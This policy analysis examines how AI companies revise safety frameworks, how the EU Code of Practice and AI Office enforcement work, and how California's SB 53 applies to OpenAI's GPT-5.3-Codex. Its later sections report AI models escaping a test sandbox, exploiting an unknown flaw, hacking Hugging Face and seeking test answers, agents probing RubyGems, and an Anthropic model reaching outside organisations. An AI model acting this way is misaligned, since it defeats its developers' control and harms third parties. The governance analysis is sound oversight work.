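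Some codes are open to argument even when the quotations are accurate. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk, and allowed its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening and uses it as a leading example. But in the changelog, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It could add that the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance, and that version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in one situation. A campaigner could fairly reply that a promise to pause had become a promise to find a substitute. Counting changes can't settle whether the commitment survived, because that is a matter of interpretation.

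Finally, every change counts equally, so abandoning a promise to delete a dangerous model's weights counts the same as holding a meeting once a year instead of twice.

### Oversight or concealment

Under the strict standard, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). This is fairly weak evidence that companies hide bad news.

On the lenient standard, the two rates are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies pointed readers to weakenings about as often as to strengthenings, but were less likely to make clear what a weakening had changed. Zhu reports that the difference on the strict standard is statistically significant (p = 0.022). However, the test treats each change as independent, even though changes in the same revision share a changelog. Zhu raises this objection to a similar test elsewhere in the paper.

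Google DeepMind's two revisions also account for much of the difference. The company fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings and none of its 23 weakenings. For the other five companies, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings.

Hiding a change makes little sense when anyone can compare the two versions, and companies were open about some of the most conspicuous weakenings. Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up promises to pause unilaterally. The changes it didn't mention were less dramatic. For instance, it dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved its commitments on security audits to another document without telling readers where to find them.

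Zhu considers an explanation that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed for the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In an organisation of specialists, nobody can see all the small departures from the rules together. Similarly, the people who write a changelog would describe the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and overlook individual commitments that changed along the way. This explanation fits the large share of partly announced changes well.

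It doesn't explain why changelogs would describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings. Zhu thinks this pattern better fits theories in which organisations display rules mainly for outsiders, but allows that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new procedures they helped create. A company's published documents aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but its internal drafts and emails might be.

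### Edits without a new version

Companies sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname. But by late March 2025, Meta had removed the words "match or" from the statement of what its framework covered, so the framework no longer applied to models that matched the frontier without exceeding it. Two copies labelled version 1.1 could therefore cover different sets of models.

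Someone has to monitor a policy page to catch unannounced edits. The Midas Project records edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones, in a public log called the AI Policy Watchtower. Such a log gives campaigners a specific edit to ask about, which is often more useful to them than a percentage. But it can't show how common unannounced changes are or whether they tend to weaken the policies, because, as Zhu notes, the project has not defined a measure or reported how reliable its entries are.

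Individual readers sometimes notice changes too. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 comparison, points out that the first version of the policy was about "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company, while the second was only about "security". Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 did not mention this.

### A duty to list changes

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, and whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. California requires large developers to justify material changes, but a company can explain why it revised a policy without identifying everything it revised.

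The entry for version 3.4 on Anthropic's website shows how such a list might work and how it could fail. Anthropic lists five changes. One is that it no longer has to share unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff, only with at least 200 employees, which is clearly a reduction. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research "to better track the threat model of concern", but readers can't tell from this whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach.

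Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy the duty, but that seems too generous. The redline for version 3.1 has 15 edited passages, six of them purely editorial, and readers have to work out which of the other nine matter. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, a redline would mark almost everything. A list of 86 changes would be tedious to read, but a regulator or watchdog could work through it.

Developers would have to decide which changes are material and in which direction they go, and they may be tempted to decide in their own favour. Encouragingly, when models recoded Zhu's sample, their codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and on its outcome. Agreement was much weaker on whether the company had announced the change, but a proper list would remove most of that uncertainty. The models were all applying Zhu's codebook, however, and companies would need similarly explicit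 rules to reach similar agreement.

Readers can compare versions only if the old ones stay available. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework with a changelog that covers four versions, but it has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. Developers could also make comparison easier by numbering their commitments and keeping the same number when the wording changes.

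OpenAI's next framework would be a good first one to publish with a full list of changes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The list would let readers see at once whether the looser description of the Critical threshold that OpenAI gave when it announced Astra has become the official one.

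## The EU Code of Practice: different versions for different readers

A list of changes is most useful when everyone reads the same framework. Under the EU Code of Practice, AI companies instead prepare different versions of their documents and give regulators more detail than they give customers or the public.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on companies that offer *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires all of these companies to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires the few companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks* (roughly, the risks of large-scale harm), keep their models secure and report serious incidents.

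The Act leaves most of the practical detail open. The European Commission appointed independent experts to work it out, and published their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) is only for providers covered by Article 55.

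Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act applies to them either way. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

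Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it complies with the Act. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, which is more specific than the Act and so easier to plan for. But signing creates no legal presumption of compliance with the Act, as Technology's Legal Edge notes in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Samwald and colleagues also state in the safety chapter that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

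Signatories to the safety chapter also agree to read each commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and of any guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A company that satisfied the letter of a commitment but not its purpose would therefore find it hard to defend itself. At Anthropic, by comparison, an employee makes the judgement calls about what the company's own policy means. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, and the companies and the regulator will probably settle many disagreements there.

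### One form, three columns

The transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that a company fills in for each model. Beside every item are boxes for three kinds of reader: the AI Office, national authorities, and *downstream providers*, which are companies that build the model into their own AI systems. A tick shows who may have the information. For some items, the readers get the same fact at different levels of precision:

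| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Number of days | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Checks for bias in the training data | Description | Description | Nothing |
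| Intended or forbidden uses | Description | Description | Description |
| Hardware needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

One of the form's examples is a model with 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The AI Office would see 73 billion, while a national authority and a downstream provider would see "50B—100B". If the company had used 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, the AI Office would see that figure, the national authority would see 10²⁵, and the downstream provider would see neither.

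The drafters presumably reasoned that an engineer needs to know roughly how large a model is, whereas exact figures would help a competitor work out how the developer trained it. That reasoning is harder to apply to bias, the problem that led to model cards. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a model has an obvious interest in how the developer looked for bias in the data, but the form entitles regulators, and not the company, to that description.

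The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* objected that a draft of the form would not give downstream providers the model's architecture, information about how the developer managed its data, or the energy used. The final form gives them a description of the architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words, and a general account of how the developer cleaned and filtered its data. It still doesn't give them the energy figure.

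All three readers receive the same description of intended uses, with a recommended length of 200 words. A company can list either the uses it intends or the ones it restricts, so two companies could both fill in this item properly and still be difficult to compare. The wording is as open to interpretation as Jigsaw's sentence about automated moderation. The form provides different versions of the numbers for different readers, but for the prose it mostly just specifies who can read it.

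Downstream providers should receive their information without having to ask. The AI Office must request what it wants, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for items strictly necessary for its work. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. A company may therefore hold the most exact version of the form without any regulator having read it. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office can also request any additional information it needs beyond the form, and companies must supply the most up-to-date version.

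The Code's model documentation form has no column for the public. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) only encouraged companies to consider publishing what they had documented. The Act separately requires them to publish a summary of their training data.

Grinnell's museum also used a standard form, but his staff tailored the information after the collectors had sent it in. The drafters of the EU form decided in advance how to tailor the information for each reader. This avoids many arguments. For example, a downstream provider that wants the exact number of parameters can't complain that the documentation is vague, because the form specifies a range for downstream providers.

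The drawback is that readers can use the information only in ways the drafters foresaw. Grinnell insisted on full notes, so later biologists could find new uses for them. But a downstream provider that finds a use for the training time will have to persuade the developer to share it.

Anyone who has the exact figure for a number in the form can check the rough one against it. If a developer tells its customers that a model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters and tells the AI Office that it has 120 billion, the AI Office can see that one of the answers is wrong. This check is possible because a fixed rule determines the rough version from the exact one, but no such rule exists for summarising a safety report.

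### The framework and the model report

Companies covered by the safety chapter write two main documents. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which is a safety framework with contents set by the Code. Samwald and colleagues require it to include:

- the points in a model's development at which the company will run lighter tests, and why it chose them;
- the criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, including a series of *risk tiers*, and the safeguards needed at each tier;
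- an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to go ahead with a model, and by what process;
- who is responsible for managing each risk, and how the company will update the framework.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, names four risks that every company has to cover: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has much the same structure, with three tiers for each of four dangers.

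The forecast goes beyond the nine common elements that METR found in the companies' own frameworks. It could be one of the most useful parts for a government, which needs time to prepare for a dangerous capability. A company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. The company also has some protection if the forecast is wrong, because the Code treats statements about future developments as subject to change.

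A company must settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the EU market, and give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of settling it. If the company meets these deadlines, the AI Office has about a week to read the framework before the model's release. For each later update, the company must add a changelog that describes "how and why" the framework has changed. This is less than the full list of changes Zhu proposes, but the AI Office will have both complete texts and can compare them.

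Companies also have to assess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think that a framework no longer works or that they aren't following it. Each assessment must record every time the company departed from its framework since the last assessment, and why. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it listed its shortcomings from its policy's first year.

The other document is the Model Report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company must submit it to the AI Office before placing a model on the market, and it must describe the model, the assessment of its systemic risks and the safeguards. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk calls these reports "basically system cards". The report is based on a cycle in which the company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards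 and assesses the risks again.

A Model Report resembles a system card in its contents, but the company has less freedom to choose its date. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the model because it considered the release experimental. Under the Code, the timing depends on whether the company has placed the model on the EU market, and the company doesn't make the final decision about what counts as doing so. People could still disagree about whether a limited release to selected customers counts.

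Incident reports have even tighter deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts them at two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The public receives much less. According to Validaitor, a compliance software company, developers share summaries of their frameworks and reports "as necessary", while protecting sensitive commercial information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice, which may well be true of risk management and of what the AI Office receives, but isn't true of publication. Anthropic already publishes system cards hundreds of pages long, so a summary would be a step backwards.

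### Enforcement so far

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. Providers of models already on the market have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

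Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to fix problems and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traces these powers to Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). When a journalist asked in September whether the Act was adequate, a Commission spokesman replied that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

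These are strong powers for a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). To help, the AI Office has opened a channel where downstream providers can report a developer whose documentation falls short. These providers can't reject the documentation themselves, but the Office might. It has also opened a complaints tool for the public and another for whistleblowers.

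Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies with the most advanced models about their duties under Article 55. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some letters were about safety and security. Others were about copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

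OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received formal requests from the AI Office, according to Euronews. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged these insufficient, according to the Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has confirmed that the requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, but has not named the companies.

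This is the clearest case so far of a regulator rejecting what a developer chose to provide. A campaigner who finds a system card inadequate can only criticise it publicly, while the AI Office can also require something better.

### Two disputes over meaning

The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it isn't clear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not report an incident in May, in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers made that incident public in September and accused the agents of trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and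 that it could not confirm the accusation.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, goes further and says that the Act required the missing report. If OpenAI's account is complete, the narrow reading is defensible, since fetching public information hardly sounds like a serious incident. But the company decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and the AI Office may need that report to judge whether the company decided correctly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

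The other dispute is whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Some lawyers say its research exemption puts such tests outside the regulator's authority. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar quoted by Soares, calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before a model reaches the market. The Commission maintains that the duties of companies with advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

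Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could check whether companies are keeping the commitments they made in the Code. This looks promising because signatories to the safety chapter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, explicitly recognise that they should assess and reduce risks during development, before a model goes on sale. However, the Code isn't supposed to create new obligations, so a company could argue that signing it doesn't extend the Act to something the Act exempts. The signature would still be awkward for the company, because it shows what the company considered good practice.

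As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the AI Office had not fined anyone, ordered a recall or formally found that a developer had broken these rules. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, seems to have left the duties described here unchanged, and the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on the date originally planned. The amendments did postpone the rules for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. National authorities are meant to use their column of the documentation form mainly to check high-risk systems built on somebody else's model, so they will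 have little reason to ask for it until those rules apply. Many of them aren't ready anyway. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

### What outsiders cannot check

Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep what companies send it confidential. Outsiders therefore don't know what OpenAI and Anthropic gave it voluntarily, whether those documents were too short, too vague or about the wrong things, or how the companies answered the formal requests. If OpenAI followed the Code, its Model Report on GPT-6 Astra should show how it applied its risk tiers to the model. The public system card doesn't contain any tiers, and nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office can say whether the report does.

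There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. It lets a company tell the AI Office exactly how its safeguards against biological weapons fail without telling the people those safeguards are meant to stop. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, since they have less reason to fear that a written warning will become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies still have reason to be careful about what they admit, because the AI Office can fine them, but the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

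Fewer people can find mistakes when a lab publishes only a summary. Readers of Anthropic's September system card could see that the summary was more definite than the body about the model's weapons capabilities, because Anthropic had published both. If Anthropic had published only the summary and sent the rest to the AI Office, the public would have had no reason to doubt the summary.

Revisions would also be harder to track. Zhu could trace hundreds of changes because the companies had published their frameworks in full. A company that publishes only a summary could weaken a commitment in the framework without changing the summary. The AI Office would receive the new version and could spot the change, but a watchdog comparing the public summaries could not.

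It matters how much one trusts the AI Office to notice such things alone. The Office has powers that campaigners lack, but outsiders have found a good deal so far, including the RubyGems incident. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post.

The AI Office could reduce the problem without publishing anything confidential by comparing each public summary with the full document and announcing whether the two are consistent. Companies could also publish the full text with sensitive passages blacked out, instead of writing a separate summary. Readers would then at least know where something was missing, and could ask the AI Office to look at those passages.

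## California's law: holding a developer to its own words

The EU's AI Office can demand documents that the public will never see, whereas California relies mostly on documents that anyone can read. Since January 2026, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers write nearly all of the framework themselves, but the state can fine them for departing from it.

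California chose this approach after a more demanding bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security" (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Newsom then convened a working group to propose an alternative (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, described the approach the group recommended in 2025 as "trust but verify".

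The reasoning is that developers know far more about their models than the state does, so the state should let them choose their own methods, make them disclose what they chose, and give other people ways to check. Those checks include outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

SB 53 does more for trust than for verification. It requires a developer to describe how it approaches the use of outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model. But it sets no minimum amount of outside testing and doesn't require the developer to act on the results.

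### What the state defines and what the developer writes

The statute, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a *frontier model*, a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on *large* frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must still publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

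The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

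These definitions limit companies' ability to use their own labels to justify a late or missing report. In spring 2025, Google defended a late model card by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An experimental release to the general public would therefore need a report on the same day. A limited release like that of Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify, because the early users may be customers, testers or both.

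Whether a model counts as "frontier" now depends on the computing power used to train it, which a developer can't change by redescribing the model. This doesn't help customers of a widely used model trained with less computing power, because that model needs no report.

Elsewhere, the statute sets the question and leaves the developer to answer it:

| Subject | Fixed by the statute | Left to the developer |
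|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | The numbers of casualties and dollars | The capability thresholds that signal such a risk |
| Framework | Ten topics it must address | The approach to each topic |
| Report at release | Seven basic facts and four summaries | Length, detail and format |
| Revised models | A new report if the model is "substantially modified" | How to decide when that has happened |
| Redactions | The permitted reasons | Which passages those reasons cover |
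| Changes to the framework | New text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | What to change, and when |

The ten topics are close to the elements that METR found in companies' existing frameworks, such as thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and internal governance. The statute adds more on internal use, requiring a developer to explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively itself and how it manages the risk that the model will get around oversight.

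The *transparency report*, due at release, starts with the kind of facts found in Mitchell and colleagues' model card, such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can put all this in a system card or model card, so a company that already publishes system cards needs no new document, but the card becomes evidence of whether the company obeyed the law.

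This clarifies the argument over the missing risk tiers in the GPT-6 Astra card. If OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the one it must follow, the card has to summarise the results of the assessments OpenAI made under it. OpenAI could argue that a summary is allowed to leave things out. The Midas Project could answer that the tier is the result, and a summary without it isn't much use. If OpenAI never assigned any tiers, the problem is more basic, because it would have skipped a step in its own procedure.

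California also handles confidential information differently from the EU, where companies may publish a summary of their safety documents. In California, the developer publishes the document itself but may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

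The public gets nothing comparable about models still inside the company. Large developers send summaries of the risks from these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

A large developer can violate the law in four ways: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a forbidden false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group and much less for the leading ones, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3% of its turnover.

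The statute doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company runs a model for a month without a safeguard that its framework requires, it might have committed one violation or thirty.

A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. This ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. A company that sincerely misreads its own policy could therefore break the law by failing to follow it, even if it hasn't violated the ban on misleading statements.

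Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A campaign group can compare the texts and complain, and a customer can cancel a contract, but a judge can decide between conflicting readings of a framework under SB 53 only if the Attorney General brings a case.

Promises about internal safeguards are almost impossible to check from outside, so the Attorney General may also need someone inside the company to explain what happened. The statute protects employees who work on these risks if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by the company to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

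The law's obvious weakness is that a developer sets the standard by which the state will judge it. A company that promises "appropriate" monitoring instead of daily monitoring probably can't break its promise, or at least not in a way anyone could prove. The law therefore gives a careful lawyer a reason to remove the details that make a framework useful to others. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it, which he thought made an apparent violation especially embarrassing (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

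### One clause in OpenAI's framework

The violation Johnston alleged concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution, and the dispute is over what the Preparedness Framework then required of OpenAI.

In that framework, OpenAI includes a table that lists capability thresholds, the risk associated with each, and "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the only requirements in the guidelines are security controls, safeguards against misuse "for external deployment", and safeguards against misalignment (the model itself working against its developer) "for large-scale internal deployment".

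The condition that OpenAI relies on is in the risk column, where OpenAI describes two dangers. Criminals could carry out many more cyberattacks, and a skilled hacking model could escape its sandbox or evade monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk. OpenAI introduces the second danger with the phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

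The Midas Project reads the wording to mean that a High rating and large-scale internal use are enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards, while OpenAI reads it as also requiring that the model have long-range autonomy. OpenAI explained its reading in a note near the end of the model's system card, where it acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

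OpenAI's reading makes sense of the table as a whole. If the safeguards address a specific risk that arises only when two abilities combine, there is little point in requiring them for a model with only one. But the same line of the safeguards column does include a condition, "large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could have stated the two-ability condition there as well.

Another part of the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. In a separate table of abilities it was still researching, OpenAI proposes responding to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in *any* category. That already covers an autonomous model with strong hacking skills, so the cybersecurity clause would add fairly little if it too applied only to autonomous models. It would still add something, because the table proposes a report on safeguards rather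 than the safeguards themselves, and OpenAI labelled its entries "potential" responses.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in passing, before the dispute began, that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is also how the Midas Project reads the clause. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents after the release and wrote on X that they didn't look ambiguous to him. On the wording alone, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument. OpenAI's account of what it meant is still believable, and the framework would be stranger if nobody at OpenAI had connected the two columns.

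### What the facts add

The clause is about internal use, so any breach would lie in how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model, and could have occurred even if OpenAI had never released it. News reports of the dispute made it sound as though OpenAI should have installed the safeguards before the release. OpenAI reported in the card that its monitoring system covered all internal use of Codex with the standard tools. This suggests a good deal of use, but OpenAI didn't say whether it considered this large-scale.

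The two sides mostly agree about whether the safeguards existed. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but "asynchronously", meaning after the fact. It conceded that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm and would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. Its defence is almost entirely that it didn't need to meet that standard yet.

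That leaves the question of whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's evidence here is thin. It told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy, based on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. In the card, it admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability and no settled threshold. The other evidence in the card is mixed:

- In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI itself wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
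- The US government's AI testing centre found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- Irregular, a security company, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. It solved none of these challenges.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour but a marked improvement in the ability to sabotage AI research when instructed to. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

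OpenAI also treated two uncertain abilities in opposite ways. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule that ability out. Its tests for autonomy were even less reliable, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had used the cautious rule for both, the safeguards would probably have been required even on its own reading of the clause. The framework does not require OpenAI to use the same rule for both. Still, a company that both interprets a condition and judges whether it has been met keeps nearly all the discretion that SB 53 was meant to reduce.

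The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI published its explanatory note with the release, in a separate document from the framework. If the note only explained what the clause had always meant, OpenAI had made no change that it needed to justify. If the note narrowed the clause, it looks like a material change, and OpenAI would have had 30 days to publish the modified framework and its reasons for the change.

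The 30-day deadline for publishing changes is a flaw in the statute. It runs from the change, so a developer could apparently weaken a commitment, release a model under the new rule and publish the new text several weeks later. Until then, outsiders would be reading a framework that no longer applied.

A court would have to decide which reading to enforce, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting a framework. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project, but a framework isn't a contract, since nobody negotiated it or paid for it. SB 53 ends with an instruction to interpret the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes. This might encourage a judge to read frameworks strictly, but that is a guess.

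### What the state did

When Nolan asked about the complaint in February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, it had announced no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's reading of the clause has therefore prevailed in practice for ten months, though no authority has endorsed it.

In July, other OpenAI models did roughly what the misalignment safeguards were supposed to prevent. During a test of hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off, they escaped OpenAI's research network and broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED's summary of OpenAI's account, they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch outside software, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and searched for the answers to their test. The models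 included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same in February, but it makes the dispute about sandboxes and internal monitoring look less like a technicality.

OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face to California. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack apparently caused none of these.

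KQED concluded that the law did not require a report and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law is less clear than that, and its wording is evidently no easier to apply than OpenAI's. An incident can occur without injury if a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Someone could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, although they would still have to show that exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer.

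Even a report would not have informed the public, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law and the Office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it.

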